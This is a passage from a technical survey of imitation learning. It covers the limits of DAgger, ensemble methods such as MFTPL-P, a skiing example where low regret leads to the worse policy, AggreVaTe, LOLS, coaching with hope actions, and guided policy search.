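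Finding such equilibria is among the hardest problems in the class PPAD, and computer scientists generally believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves every problem in that class. An algorithm that guaranteed dynamic regret growing like N^(1−γ) for some fixed γ > 0, in time polynomial in the numbers of rounds, states, actions and policies, would give every problem in PPAD a randomised polynomial-time solution. This applies even to algorithms with enough time to list every policy, because the running time may grow with the number of policies.

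The result doesn't rule out fast algorithms for particular tasks, and other researchers have achieved low dynamic regret with strongly convex losses. But a limited learner with discrete actions isn't generally guaranteed the smaller class error that comes with the per-round benchmark.

### Perturbed ensembles: MFTPL-P

In 2024 Li and Zhang replaced the requirement of a small distinguishing set with the requirement that the learner can draw states from a covering distribution, like the one used in the previous section to bound the class error in advance. This new requirement does not restrict the policy class.

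The algorithm is called MFTPL-P, short for "Mixed Follow the Perturbed Leader with Poisson perturbations". In each round it does the following:

1. It draws a random number of states from the covering distribution and gives each a random action as its label.
2. It adds these made-up examples to all the expert's labels so far and trains a policy on the result.
3. It repeats steps 1 and 2 with fresh random examples until it has an ensemble of E policies.
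4. The ensemble controls the system, with a randomly drawn member acting at each step, and the expert labels the states visited. These labels join the permanent data, while the made-up examples do not.

If the expert's labels clearly favour one policy, a few random labels don't change the result, and all members of the ensemble agree. If two policies are nearly tied, the random labels lead some members to choose one policy and some the other. In the three-state task, DAgger switches between "always left" and "always right" when the label counts are close, whereas the members of an ensemble would split between the two.

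The ensemble also addresses the coin-toss problem. With many members, the random differences between them average out, and the mixed policy becomes almost a fixed function of the data. The next states then barely depend on a random choice.

The number of labels needed grows with u²T²/ε², as for LOGGER-M, and with the square root of the covering ratio. This ratio compares how often a policy visits a state with the state's probability under the covering distribution, taking the largest value over all policies and states. If it rises from 10 to 1,000, the learner needs about ten times as many labels. The computational demands are heavier. The proof sets E, the number of policies per round, to N × A × ln(NS), where N is the number of rounds, A the number of actions and S the number of states. With 1,000 rounds, two actions and a million states, E is about 41,000. The proof also assumes that training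 always finds the policy with the fewest errors, which training a neural network does not guarantee.

Bootstrap-DAgger is a simpler variant that needs no covering distribution. Each member of the ensemble trains on its own resample of the expert-labeled examples, drawn with replacement and as large as the original dataset. Each resample repeats some examples and omits others (about 37% in a large dataset), so the members differ. Li and Zhang give no regret bound for this version.

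### Experiments with small learners

Li and Zhang tested both algorithms on four simulated robots learning to move. The experts were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, trained by reinforcement learning. In the unrealizable setting, the learners had a single, much smaller hidden layer. All methods received 50 expert labels per round.

| Robot | State features | Action dimensions | Learner's hidden units | Total labels |
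|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 28 | 8 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Hopper | 11 | 3 | 8 | 2,000 |
| Half-Cheetah | 18 | 6 | 12 | 2,500 |
| Walker2D | 18 | 6 | 24 | 2,500 |

On Ant, this gives the learner roughly 150 parameters and the expert roughly 6,500. Li and Zhang ran each method with ten random seeds and chose the number of rounds so that DAgger learned fairly quickly without converging almost at once.

MFTPL-P with 25 members and 15 made-up examples each was the best method in most cases, and Bootstrap-DAgger with 25 members roughly matched it. With five members, Bootstrap-DAgger did nearly as well, and it beat DAgger and behavioural cloning on all four robots when the learner was too small to represent the expert. The ensembles learned faster and ended at a higher reward, most clearly when the learners were small. In a second set of runs, where the learner could represent the expert's average action,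 DAgger matched five-member Bootstrap-DAgger on Hopper. A single policy trained on a resample did worse than DAgger, presumably because it ignores part of the data. Training five members took about twice as long as DAgger, and 25 took about five times as long.

Li and Zhang also tried linear learners on Ant and Hopper. The learners obtained useful rewards even though they could not represent the expert, and using 7 or 15 made-up examples usually gave better results than DAgger. Using more eventually hurt performance. States from earlier DAgger runs made better perturbations than states drawn uniformly at random.

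The comparison somewhat favours MFTPL-P, because its covering distribution came from ten additional DAgger runs, and the other methods, including Bootstrap-DAgger, had no access to those states. Bootstrap-DAgger's results are therefore better evidence that ensembles help.

These experiments do not test the linear-regret theorem directly. The robots' actions are continuous and training minimised a squared error, so DAgger's difficulties here may not be the same as those in the three-state task.

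### Better data, not averaging

An ensemble might help because it collects more useful data, or because the average of several policies is itself a better policy. The second explanation is plausible for small learners, because averaging five networks with four hidden units each amounts to using one network with 20 hidden units.

To separate the effect of the data from that of the ensemble's extra capacity, Li and Zhang trained a single policy on the data that five-member Bootstrap-DAgger collected, and a five-member ensemble on the data that DAgger collected. On Ant and Hopper, the single policy matched Bootstrap-DAgger, and the ensemble did no better than DAgger. The gain therefore came from the data, and the extra capacity made little difference.

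The choice of states can matter a great deal even when the number of labels is the same. On Hopper, with learners large enough to represent the expert's average action, policies trained on the expert's states earned an average reward of 1,320, compared with 2,470 for policies trained on the states DAgger visited.

Maps of the visited states suggest that DAgger and the ensemble methods covered similar regions overall, but that the ensembles reached regions outside the expert's usual path in earlier rounds and so received the expert's corrections there sooner. Li and Zhang made these maps for learners that could represent the expert's average action, and small learners may behave differently.

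## When low regret leads to the worse policy

Mixed policies and ensembles make low regret achievable again, but when the learner cannot represent the expert, low regret can lead to a bad policy. In an appendix to their 2024 paper, Li and Zhang describe a task on which every learner with low regret ends up with the worse of two available policies. An anonymous reviewer had pointed them to a similar example in a university course assignment.

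### The skiing example

Li and Zhang present the task as learning to ski from an expert. An episode has T steps, and the skier chooses between two routes at the first step.

- The easy route costs 1/T per step, or 1 in total, whatever the skier does on it.
- The fast route costs nothing at the first step. At the second step comes a difficult turn. A skier who makes the turn pays nothing for the rest of the episode. A skier who misses it falls and pays 1 at that step and at every later one, or T − 1 in total.

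The expert takes the fast route, makes the turn and has a cost of 0. The learner's class has two policies, and neither can make the turn. The easy-route policy doesn't need to, so its cost is 1. The fast-route policy starts out like the expert but misses the turn, so its cost is T − 1, or 9 when T = 10.

After the turn, and anywhere on the easy route, actions have no effect, so we can count both policies as agreeing with the expert there. With T = 10, the disagreements are then as follows:

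- On the states that the easy-route policy visits, it disagrees with the expert once in ten steps, at the start. The fast-route policy would not disagree at all.
- On the states that the fast-route policy visits, it disagrees once, at the turn. The easy-route policy would disagree twice, at the start and at the turn.

The fast-route policy's loss is lower by 0.1 in both cases, or 1/T for a general horizon T. It is therefore the best policy in hindsight, and the learner's total regret is 1/T times the number of rounds in which it played the easy-route policy. To keep its average regret below 0.001 with T = 10, the learner must play the easy-route policy in fewer than 1% of rounds. As the average regret goes to zero, the average cost per episode goes to 9.

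Mixed policies do not change this, because the same argument applies to their weights. Hedge starts with equal weights, which give an expected cost of 5. With η chosen for a run of 1,000 rounds, the expected cost rises to about 6.4 after 100 rounds and 9.0 after 1,000. DAgger reaches the fast-route policy sooner, because the expert's first demonstration and every later batch of labels favour it.

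In the three-state task of the previous section, the labels always favoured the policy that the learner was not playing, so low regret was impossible. Here the labels favour the same policy in every round, so low regret is easy to reach, but it leads the learner to the worse policy.

### The expert and the best policy in the class

DAgger's theorem holds in this example, and its bound is exact. Missing the turn adds 9 to the cost even if the expert takes over afterwards, so u = 9. Once the learner settles on the fast-route policy, the class error is 0.1, and uTε_N = 9 × 10 × 0.1 = 9.

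The theorem compares the learner with the expert. A guarantee relative to the class would instead have the form

J(π) ≤ min over π′ in Π of J(π′) + a small amount

and in the skiing example it would require a cost close to 1. Regret looks like such a comparison, but it charges the easy-route policy for missing a turn that this policy would never reach.

A guarantee relative to the expert and one relative to the best policy in the class are nearly equivalent when the learner can get close to the expert. If the expert is at least as good as every policy in the class, a learner within 0.5 of the expert is also within 0.5 of the best policy in the class. The guarantees differ when no policy in the class comes near the expert, because a bound relative to the expert must then be so loose that both good and bad policies satisfy it. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore take the best policy the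 learner can represent as their target. In one of their examples, a robot arm can bring a peg close to a hole, as a person would, but lacks the sense of touch needed to insert it. Copying how the person approaches the hole therefore does little to help the robot complete the task.

DAgger's last step returns the policy that did best on validation episodes, which helps only if some round produced the easy-route policy. Follow-the-Leader never produces that policy after the first demonstration. If training started from the easy-route policy, validation could recover it, but only by measuring task cost, because each policy disagrees with the expert once in ten steps in the states it visits. With Hedge, the best policy in the run is the even mixture it started with.

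### Labels that give the expert's cost-to-go

DAgger counts all disagreements equally, so telling the learner how bad each action is might fix the problem. AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), which Ross and Bagnell introduced in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, does this. Their motivating example is a car near the edge of a cliff. DAgger may learn a policy that drives straight off, because that policy may be easy to fit to the expert's labels, since the expert would also go straight once the car has gone over.

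AggreVaTe's labels are estimates of the expert's cost-to-go, meaning the total cost of taking an action now and letting the expert finish the episode. Each round repeats these steps over a number of episodes and then retrains:

1. The current policy controls the system up to a randomly chosen step.
2. The learner tries some action there, for instance a random one.
3. The expert takes over until the end of the episode, and the algorithm records the cost from the tried action onwards.
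4. The record joins those from earlier rounds, and the learner trains a policy to choose actions with a low recorded cost.

The guarantee resembles DAgger's. Apart from a term that vanishes with more rounds,

J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T(ε_class + regret / N)

where ε_class is the smallest average extra cost-to-go that any policy in the class achieves on the visited states. The recovery cost u has gone from the formula because each label already contains the price of the mistake. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, show that DAgger is the special case in which the cost is the distance from the expert's action. They also point out that ε_class can be negative, if some policy in the class would improve on the expert in the states visited.

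Cost-to-go labels work well when the learner can come close to the expert. Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues (2017) adapted the method to neural networks in *Deeply AggreVaTeD*. In some tasks their policies outperformed a suboptimal expert, although their guarantee for AggreVaTe assumes that the policy class contains the expert. In parsing handwritten algebra, they report 92% correct links for their best network and 83% for DAgger. The DAgger figure comes from an earlier project with a different kind of classifier, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels.

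In the skiing example, the new labels don't change which policy low regret favors. At the start, the easy route has an expected cost of 1 and the fast route a cost of 0, since the expert would make the turn. At the turn, making it costs 0 and missing it costs 9. The labels record the fall, but both policies miss the turn, so the 9 counts equally against each. On the fast-route policy's states, the extra cost averages 0.9 per step for that policy and 1.0 for the easy-route policy. The difference is 0.1, the same as on the easy route, so low regret still leads to the fast route.

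Cheng and Boots describe AggreVaTe as roughly one step of policy iteration starting from the expert. Policy iteration improves a policy by choosing the action that would be best now if the old policy chose all later actions. When the old policy is the expert, that action suits a learner that can continue more or less as the expert would.

Ross and Bagnell had themselves illustrated the difficulty with a driver choosing between a short, narrow road with cliffs on both sides and a longer, safe one. If the expert can drive the narrow road but no policy in the class can, AggreVaTe still favours the narrow road, and the learner may eventually drive off a cliff.

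*Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang et al., 2015) proves a related result, using an example in which two later states look identical to the learner but the expert acts differently in each. If the expert finishes the episode, one initial action leads to a loss of 1 and the other to a slightly larger loss, so a learner with zero regret chooses the former. But this learner has to choose the same action in both later states, and changing only its first decision would reduce its loss by an amount that can be arbitrarily large.

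### A larger class or a cheaper recovery

Enlarging the class helps only if some of the new policies can make the turn. If you added a thousand policies that all miss it, AggreVaTe would still choose the fast route, because the 9 would count against every one of them. If the added policies include the expert, zero regret implies zero cost.

In an intermediate case, we add a policy that takes the easy route but would make the turn if it ever got there. Its extra cost-to-go averages 0.1 whatever states the learner visits, since its only mistake is the choice of route. So ε_class is at most 0.1, and AggreVaTe's bound limits the learner's cost to about 1. The new policy doesn't help DAgger. On the fast route, it and the fast-route policy each disagree with the expert once, and on the easy route only the new policy does, so low regret still leads to the fall. Cost-to-go labels can therefore help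 a limited learner, but only if some policy in the class does well, by the expert's cost-to-go, in whatever states the learner visits during training.

The danger seems to disappear when the learner can recover from a mistake with little penalty. If the total penalty for missing the turn were only 1, the fast-route policy would do no worse than the easy-route policy.

However, as with the skidding car, the learner may be unable to recover even when u is small. Suppose the fast route needs a turn at every step from the second onwards, and a skier who misses one falls, incurs a cost of 1 and gets up on the same slope. The expert can recover from any single fall, so u = 1. The fast-route policy cannot turn at all, so it falls nine times and its total cost is still 9. Its loss is again 0.1 lower than the easy-route policy's on any states, so a low-regret learner still chooses it.

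With repeated falls, the fast-route policy's training loss is much higher. It disagrees with the expert in 90% of steps, whereas the 10% in the original example could pass for a good fit. When u is 1 and T is 10, a learner that disagrees in only 10% of steps on its own states can't be more than 1 unit worse than the expert. Easy recovery doesn't stop DAgger from choosing the wrong route, but the chosen policy can then be much worse than the expert only if its training loss is also high.

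### Letting the learner finish the episode: LOLS

The cost-to-go misleads the skier because it is calculated as if the expert will make the turn. If the learner's policy finishes the episode instead, the fast route has a cost of 9 and the easy route a cost of 1, so the labels correctly favor the easy route.

Chang and colleagues' algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), uses both kinds of label. They designed it for structured prediction, where a program builds an output such as the parse of a sentence through a series of decisions. For each training example it does the following:

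1. The current policy makes the first t decisions. The algorithm does this for every t from 0 to T − 1.
2. At the state it reaches, the algorithm tries every available action.
3. After each action, the expert finishes the episode with probability β, and the current policy finishes it otherwise. Such a continuation is called a roll-out.
4. The algorithm compares the final losses and updates the policy to favour the cheaper actions.

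At the end it returns an average policy, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it throughout.

For the skier, the fast route now has an average cost of 9(1 − β). With β = 1/2 that is 4.5, compared with 1 for the easy route, so the learner takes the easy route, as it would for any β below 8/9. With β = 1, LOLS is almost the same as AggreVaTe and makes the same mistake.

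The guarantee that Chang and colleagues prove has two parts:

β × [J(π) − J(expert)] + (1 − β) × G(π) ≤ Tδ

G(π) measures how much the learner could still save through one-step changes. For each step, we calculate the saving from letting another policy in the class decide at that step alone and then following π again, and we add up these savings. A policy is locally optimal if no single such change helps. The easy-route policy is locally optimal, but the fast-route policy is far from it because changing its first action saves 8 units.

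The quantity δ falls as regret falls, but may not reach zero. For the easy-route policy with β = 1/2, both sides of the inequality equal 0.5, because the policy remains 1 unit worse than the expert. Chang and colleagues note that some gap can remain even if the policy class is unrestricted, because a single action must do well on average over two continuations.

Local optimality is also a weaker aim than finding the best policy in the class. Suppose the skier's class contains the expert, and training starts from the easy-route policy. The learner must both take the fast route and make the turn to match the expert. Neither change alone lowers its cost, so the easy-route policy is still locally optimal. With β = 1/2, the labels at the start favour the easy route on average, and LOLS can stay there at a cost of 1. With AggreVaTe, the learner would take the fast route, collect labels for the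 turn and end with a cost of 0. The expert's cost-to-go is therefore the better guide if the learner can follow the expert, and otherwise the learner's own is better, but it is usually unknown before training which case applies.

Chang and colleagues tested different roll-outs on English dependency parsing, in which the program must find the word that each word depends on. The table shows the percentage of words for which the program found the right one. In every test, the learner made the decisions before the roll-out.

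| Expert | Expert finishes | Either, β = 1/2 | Learner finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

Mixing the roll-outs clearly protects the learner from a poor expert. Only the first row comes close to testing an expert that is too good for the learner to match, and mixing made almost no difference there. In a second task, labelling parts of speech with an optimal expert, mixing lowered accuracy from 95.6% to 94.1%. So the experiments do not show that LOLS helps a learner that cannot match its expert. The argument that it does relies on examples like the skiing one.

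A later variant for language models, in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), replaces the random choice with a schedule. The learner trains on the expert's cost-to-go for a set number of iterations and then switches to reinforcement learning. In the skiing example, the learner would learn the fast route in the first phase and have to unlearn it in the second.

### The price in roll-outs

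LOLS needs one roll-out for every action at every step. With T = 100 and two actions, a single training example takes 200 roll-outs and roughly 10,000 steps, whereas DAgger gets 100 labels from one episode of 100 steps. A parser can save its state and restart from it, so the extra steps take little time. A robot usually cannot do this and would need a new episode for each roll-out.

AggreVaTe has a milder form of the same problem, since it gets one label per episode. Ross and Bagnell suggest training with DAgger first, then refining the result with fewer cost-to-go labels. In the skiing example, both stages would favour the fast route.

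Reaching a local optimum can also take a very long time. Chang and colleagues consider policies whose action depends only on the step number, so with two actions and T steps, each policy is a string of T bits. They construct costs for which any algorithm that changes one bit at a time needs a number of updates proportional to 2^T, even with access to the exact cost of every neighbouring policy. For T = 30, 2^T is about a billion. The construction does not work for some losses, including one that counts wrong decisions.

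### Why a guarantee against the whole class is hard

Ross and Bagnell's 2014 paper does contain a bound relative to the class. Their second algorithm, NRPI (No-Regret Policy Iteration), draws states from a fixed distribution, tries an action and lets the learner finish. For every policy π′ in the class,

J(π) ≤ J(π′) + T × regret / N + T × Q_max × D

where Q_max is the largest possible cost-to-go. D measures how far the states that π′ visits differ from the fixed distribution, on a scale from 0 to 2.

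If the states come from the expert, this guarantee is not useful for the skier. The expert and the easy-route policy share only the first of their ten states, so D = 1.8, and the last term is 10 × 9 × 1.8 = 162. If the states came from the easy-route policy itself, D would be 0 and the learner would be guaranteed to do as well as that policy in the long run. But choosing those states requires knowing where the best policy goes. Ross and Bagnell considered adjusting the distribution during training, but knew of no method guaranteed to shift it to the right states.

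Li and Zhang leave a global guarantee as an open problem. They conjecture that, without further assumptions about the expert, it may be as hard as agnostic reinforcement learning, in which a learner must find by trial and error a policy nearly as good as the best in a given class, even if the class contains no optimal policy. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a result that for some classes the number of trials must grow in proportion to the smallest of three numbers: the number of policies, the number of possible action sequences, and the number of states times the number of actions. The paper's own lower bound, for learners that can query the action values of an expert the class cannot represent, supports the conjecture.

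With only two skiing policies, the learner can find the better one by running each once and comparing their costs, provided it can observe the costs, which it cannot in most imitation problems. Realistic policy classes are too large for this approach. With two actions and T = 100 there are 2^100 action sequences, and a neural network or even the linear kart controller has too many possible settings to try one by one.

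The conjecture concerns arbitrary experts, but sometimes the expert is a program that researchers can retrain. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trains the expert with a penalty for visiting states where the learner's actions differ from the expert's. In the skiing example, a penalty greater than 1 for reaching the turn would make the easy route the expert's best choice, and low regret would then lead the learner to take it too. In a maze where standard imitation methods never reached the target, this method performed better. *Teacher-Student Representational Alignment for Reinforcement Learning-Driven Imitation Learning* (2026) later reported that it left a smaller gap between expert and learner than behavioural cloning did.

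In most of these experiments, the expert has information that the learner lacks, which can cause a similar failure. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) gives the example of a row of doors, one of which hides a reward of 2 and the others a penalty of 2. The expert knows the right door and opens it. A learner that imitates the expert without knowing this picks at random, and with nine doors it loses 1.56 on average. *RAIL* (2026) reports that errors of this kind drive learners into unfamiliar states and prevent them from recovering. An expert that is a person or a fixed program cannot be retrained, but coaching can still replace its labels with easier ones.

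## Coaching: labels that are easier to learn

He and colleagues proposed coaching for tasks where the expert performs far better than any policy in the learner's class. It works like DAgger, except that the label may be an action slightly worse than the expert's that the learner's current policy already favours. Over the rounds, the labels move towards the expert's actions and eventually match them.

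### The hope action

Each action a in a state s has a task loss L(s, a) between 0 and 1. The learner's current policy also gives each action a score, which is higher the more the policy favours it. The hope action is the one that maximises

λ × score(s, a) − L(s, a)

With λ = 0, the label is the action with the smallest loss, which is how He and colleagues define the expert's action. With a very large λ, the losses have little effect, and the label is the action the learner would have taken.

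For example, suppose a skidding kart has three options. The last three columns give the formula's value for three settings of λ.

| Action | Loss | Score | λ = 1 | λ = 0.37 | λ = 0.14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countersteer (expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Ease off the throttle | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | **0.12** | −0.02 |
| Brake hard | 0.4 | 1 | **0.6** | −0.03 | −0.26 |

The label is "brake hard" when λ is above 0.75, "ease off" when it is between about 0.17 and 0.75, and "countersteer" below that. In a real run the scores change too. A round of "brake hard" labels will probably raise the score of braking, so λ has to fall further before the label changes. Scores also have no natural unit. Doubling all the weights of a linear policy doesn't change which actions it picks, but it has the same effect on the hope action as doubling λ.

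Coaching requires the expert to provide a loss for every action, while DAgger requires only the expert's choice. A planning program that compares actions can supply these losses, but a human driver would have to rate how bad each alternative was.

In the first round λ is 0, so the learner trains on the expert's own demonstrations. In every later round, the algorithm takes the states that the current policy reached and labels them with hope actions, using that policy's scores and the current λ. It then reduces λ. The other steps are the same as in DAgger.

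Coaching does not relabel old data. A "brake hard" label from an early round stays in the dataset after the coach has switched to "countersteer" labels, and the later labels outweigh it only as they accumulate.

### The origin in machine translation

The idea of coaching comes from statistical machine translation. Statistical translation programs generated many candidate translations of a sentence, scored each with a weighted sum of features, and output the one with the highest score. Training the weights required choosing one candidate as the target, such as the one with the highest BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations.

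Chiang, Marton and Resnik (2008), in *Online Large-Margin Training of Syntactic and Structural Translation Features*, saw two problems with this choice. Because the data are noisy, a translation may get its high BLEU score by using peculiar rules that the model should not learn. It may also be so far from the translations the model scores highly that training towards it causes "violent updates" to the weights. Liang and colleagues had earlier searched only among the n candidates with the highest model scores, and had to find n by experiment. Chiang and colleagues dropped this cut-off and chose as the target the candidate with the highest sum of BLEU score and model score. This is the hope action with λ = 1 and BLEU in place of the negative loss. In the example they plot, these targets have nearly the highest BLEU available and are much closer to the candidates the model scores highest.

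Chiang and colleagues kept the balance between the two terms fixed, whereas He and colleagues let it shift towards the expert. They also had different reasons for avoiding the best target. In translation, the target with the highest BLEU score may itself be a bad example, but in coaching the expert's action is better, and the only reason to avoid it is that the learner can't imitate it. Success in translation is therefore weak evidence that coaching will work.

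### The two theorems

Write ℓ̃_i(π) for the average surrogate loss of π on round i's states when the labels are hope actions. The coached class error ε̃_N is the smallest average of these losses that any single policy achieves over N rounds. He and colleagues' main result, Theorem 4, has the same form as DAgger's guarantee. After a number of rounds of order uT log T, some policy from the run satisfies

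J(π) ≤ J(expert) + uTε̃_N + O(1)

This would be a large improvement if ε̃_N were much smaller than ε_N. He et al. argue that adjusting λ can always make the labels easier to learn, but requires a few more rounds.

Theorem 6 supplies the regret bound behind this. It assumes that the score is linear, w·φ(s, a), with weights of length at most C and features of length at most R. It also assumes that λ never rises, and that the loss of the expert's action differs from the alternative's by at least some amount g. Let n_λ be the last round in which λ is at least g/(2RC), and ℓ_max the largest possible surrogate loss. Then

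[ℓ₁(π₁) + … + ℓ_N(π_N)] − Nε̃_N ≤ 2ℓ_max n_λ + O(log N)

The left side evaluates the learner against the expert's labels but the best policy in hindsight against the coach's labels, so it is not regret in the usual sense.

The proof has three steps:

1. Follow-the-Leader picks π_{i+1} to fit all hope labels up to round i. A learner that could use each of these policies one round early would do at least as well as the best single policy, so ℓ̃₁(π₂) + … + ℓ̃_N(π_{N+1}) is at most Nε̃_N.
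2. Using π_i in round i instead of π_{i+1} adds only an amount of order log N, because with a strongly convex loss successive policies differ less and less.
3. Replacing the coach's labels with the expert's changes the loss only in states where the two differ. For that, λ times the score advantage of the coach's action must outweigh its extra loss. The score advantage is at most 2RC and the extra loss at least g, so the labels cannot differ once λ is below g/(2RC). Only the first n_λ rounds contribute.

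If λ shrinks exponentially, n_λ is small. Suppose λ is 1 in round 2 and falls by a factor of e each round, scores differ by at most 10, and losses differ by at least 0.01. The coach's labels are then identical to the expert's once λ drops below 0.001, which happens in round 9.

### Is the bound really lower than DAgger's?

He and colleagues conclude that coaching has a lower regret bound than learning from the expert directly. Their assumptions imply the opposite when both methods visit the same states. The following argument is not in their paper.

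After round n_λ the two sets of labels are identical, so every policy has the same loss under both. Before that, its loss in a round can differ by at most ℓ_max, provided that ℓ_max limits the loss of every policy in the class. Averaging over N rounds gives

|ε̃_N − ε_N| ≤ ℓ_max n_λ / N

So coaching can lower the class error by at most ℓ_max n_λ/N, while Theorem 6 adds 2ℓ_max n_λ/N to the bound. The coached guarantee is therefore weaker than DAgger's by at least ℓ_max n_λ/N. The factor of two comes from adding up two cases that never occur in the same state, so a more careful proof could remove it, but the coached guarantee would then at best match DAgger's.

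If n_λ = 8, ℓ_max = 2 and DAgger's class error is 0.2 after 1,000 rounds, the coached class error on the same states is at least 0.184. Adding the extra term of 0.032 makes the coached bound on the learner's average loss at least 0.216, compared with 0.2 for DAgger. Both figures exclude the logarithmic term that the bounds share. The two bounds converge as the number of rounds increases.

In practice the two methods don't visit the same states. As in Laskey and colleagues' three-step task, a few early labels can determine which states the learner sees for the rest of training. Coaching may lead the learner into easier states, where it can also fit the expert's labels well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, and the early labels could just as well lead it into harder ones. The argument is also of little use for short runs. If training lasts 15 rounds and the coach differs from the expert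 until round 8, the coached labels make up a large part of the data.

A coach can lower the class error permanently if λ stays above zero. Since the hope action maximises the formula, its loss exceeds the expert's by a limited amount:

L(s, hope) − L(s, expert) ≤ λ × [score(s, hope) − score(s, expert)]

For the kart at λ = 0.37, this allows "ease off" an extra loss of up to 0.22, and the actual extra loss is 0.1. But L is the loss of a single step, and an action that adds little loss now may lead to much larger losses later.

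The limit becomes more useful if the coach uses the expert's cost-to-go. A poster on the same work by He and colleagues leaves room for this by replacing L with C(s, a), the expert's own measure of an action's quality. Let Δ be the largest difference between two scores. Whenever the learner follows the coach, it then adds at most λΔ to the expected total cost, and whenever it does not, it adds at most u. Summing over the episode, a learner that disagrees with the coach in a fraction δ of its states satisfies

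J(π) ≤ J(expert) + T(uδ + λΔ)

This bound, which also isn't in the paper, shows how easier labels could help. With T = 100 and u = 5, a learner that disagrees with the expert 10% of the time has a bound of 50 units. If a coach with λΔ = 0.1 reduced disagreement to 2%, the bound would be 20. Such a coach can exist only if the task allows actions that are nearly as good as the expert's and that a single policy in the class can produce.

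### Coaching the skier

In Li and Zhang's skiing example, coaching does not lead the learner to the safer policy. Suppose T = 10 and an action scores 1 if the learner's current policy would choose it and 0 otherwise. The relevant immediate losses are 0.1 for starting on the easy route and 1 for missing the turn.

The first round uses the expert's labels, and the best fit is the fast-route policy. In later rounds, the formula gives these values:

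- At the start, the fast route has the value λ and the easy route −0.1, so the label is "fast" for any λ.
- At the turn, missing it has the value λ − 1 and making it 0. The label is "make the turn" if λ is below 1 and "miss the turn" if λ is above 1.

On this task, coaching is the same as DAgger when λ is below 1. When λ is above 1, every label matches what the fast-route policy already does, so the training error falls from 0.1 to zero, but the cost stays at 9. No value of λ produces the label "easy", because at the first step the easy route has a higher cost and the learner favours it less. Replacing the immediate loss with the cost-to-go moves the threshold from 1 to 9 but doesn't change the result.

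Judged by training error alone, coaching would appear to have solved the problem, whereas DAgger's error of 0.1 at least shows that the learner is failing to do something the expert does.

A learner that starts with the easy-route policy does better for a while. At the start, "easy" now has value λ − 0.1 and "fast" has value 0, so the coach's label is "easy" as long as λ is above 0.1. If λ starts at 1 and falls by a factor of e each round, the label is "easy" in the first three rounds and "fast" in all later ones. After seven rounds there are four "fast" labels and three "easy" ones, and the learner switches to the fast route. A fixed λ of 0.5 would have kept it on the easy route permanently, but only because it started there.

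Coaching can also smooth training without improving the result. On the three-state task, where DAgger keeps switching between "always left" and "always right", a λ above 1 makes the coach's labels match the learner's current policy, whichever of the two it is. The switching stops and the training error is zero, but each episode still costs 9.

### The feature-selection experiments

In the task on which He and colleagues tested coaching, a policy buys measurements, or features, one at a time for a classifier that already exists, and decides when to stop and let it answer. The loss is

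L(s, a) = α × (cost of the features bought so far) − (classifier's margin after action a)

The margin measures how clearly the classifier favours the correct class, and α sets how much cost matters. The expert tries every available action and takes the one with the lowest immediate loss. It is greedy rather than optimal because finding the best set of features would mean searching too many combinations.

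The researchers used three datasets (radar signals, handwritten digits and image segments) from the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning benchmarks. They assigned random costs to the features and tried seven values of α from 0 to 2. As in the calculations above, λ was 1 in the second round and fell by a factor of e each round, so by round 15 it was about two millionths.

On the digits with α = 0.5, DAgger improved sharply in the second round, while coaching improved in smaller, steadier steps and reached a higher reward by the end of the 15 rounds. Across the three datasets, coaching achieved higher accuracy than DAgger at a lower feature cost in almost all settings. Choosing features separately for each example also gave considerably higher accuracy at low feature cost than two fixed orderings of the features, and was sometimes more accurate than using every feature. He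 et al. present the comparisons as curves and do not report the number of runs.

The learned policies remained far behind the expert, and the limited policy class is not the only possible reason, because only the expert knew the correct class of each example. At the first step, the learner's inputs are almost the same for every example. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) gives a formula for the highest agreement that any learner can reach in this situation:

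highest agreement = average over x of [max over a of P(expert takes a | learner sees x)]

If ten digits are equally common and the expert makes a different first purchase for each, the best possible learner matches that purchase one time in ten.

Missing information could also explain why coaching helped. All examples look alike at the start, so the learner gives its possible purchases the same scores each time. While λ is large, the coach will therefore tend to recommend the same first purchase for every digit, and the labels for that step stop contradicting each other, whatever the size of the learner's policy class. The contradictions return as λ falls.

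The researchers could have separated the two causes by giving the learner the correct class as an extra input and measuring how much of the gap remained. *RAIL* includes a control of this kind. On three tasks that the expert always solved, DAgger's learner succeeded 38%, 15% and 84% of the time. When the learners received the same information as the expert, DAgger and the other imitation methods matched or approached the expert's performance, so the policy class was already large enough.

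### Teachers that stay close to the learner

A coach changes one label at a time, but an expert that is a planning program can replan the whole episode to suit the learner's abilities. Guided policy search, a family of methods from robotics, works this way. In *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies*, Levine, Finn and colleagues (2015) used it to train a neural network with 92,000 parameters that turned camera images directly into motor commands for a robot. The robot learned tasks such as screwing a cap onto a bottle and hanging a coat hanger on a rack.

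The teachers were simple controllers, each optimised for one starting position, and they had access to the system's full state. Training alternated between teaching the network to copy the controllers and improving the controllers at the task while adapting them to the network's current behaviour. When this process converges, teacher and learner behave the same way. Levine and colleagues contrast this with methods such as DAgger, which typically do not specify how to adapt the supervision to the policy.

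Convergence removes the disagreement between teacher and learner, but the teacher may have lost a lot of performance by then. *Guided Policy Search as Approximate Mirror Descent* (Montgomery, 2016) notes that the guarantees are asymptotic and local, and that it is unclear how much a policy improves in a few rounds. With only a local guarantee, the learner can settle on a policy much worse than the best in its class.

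Kahn, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *PLATO*, adapted the teacher for a different purpose. Their teacher is a program that replans a drone's flight at every step. It minimises

expected cost + λ × KL(teacher's actions, learner's actions)

where the KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. This teacher flies the drone during training, so the states resemble those the learner would reach, but a half-trained network never has control. The labels come from the same planner without the second term. PLATO therefore adapts the states and leaves the labels alone, while coaching does the reverse.

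| Method | In control during training | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|
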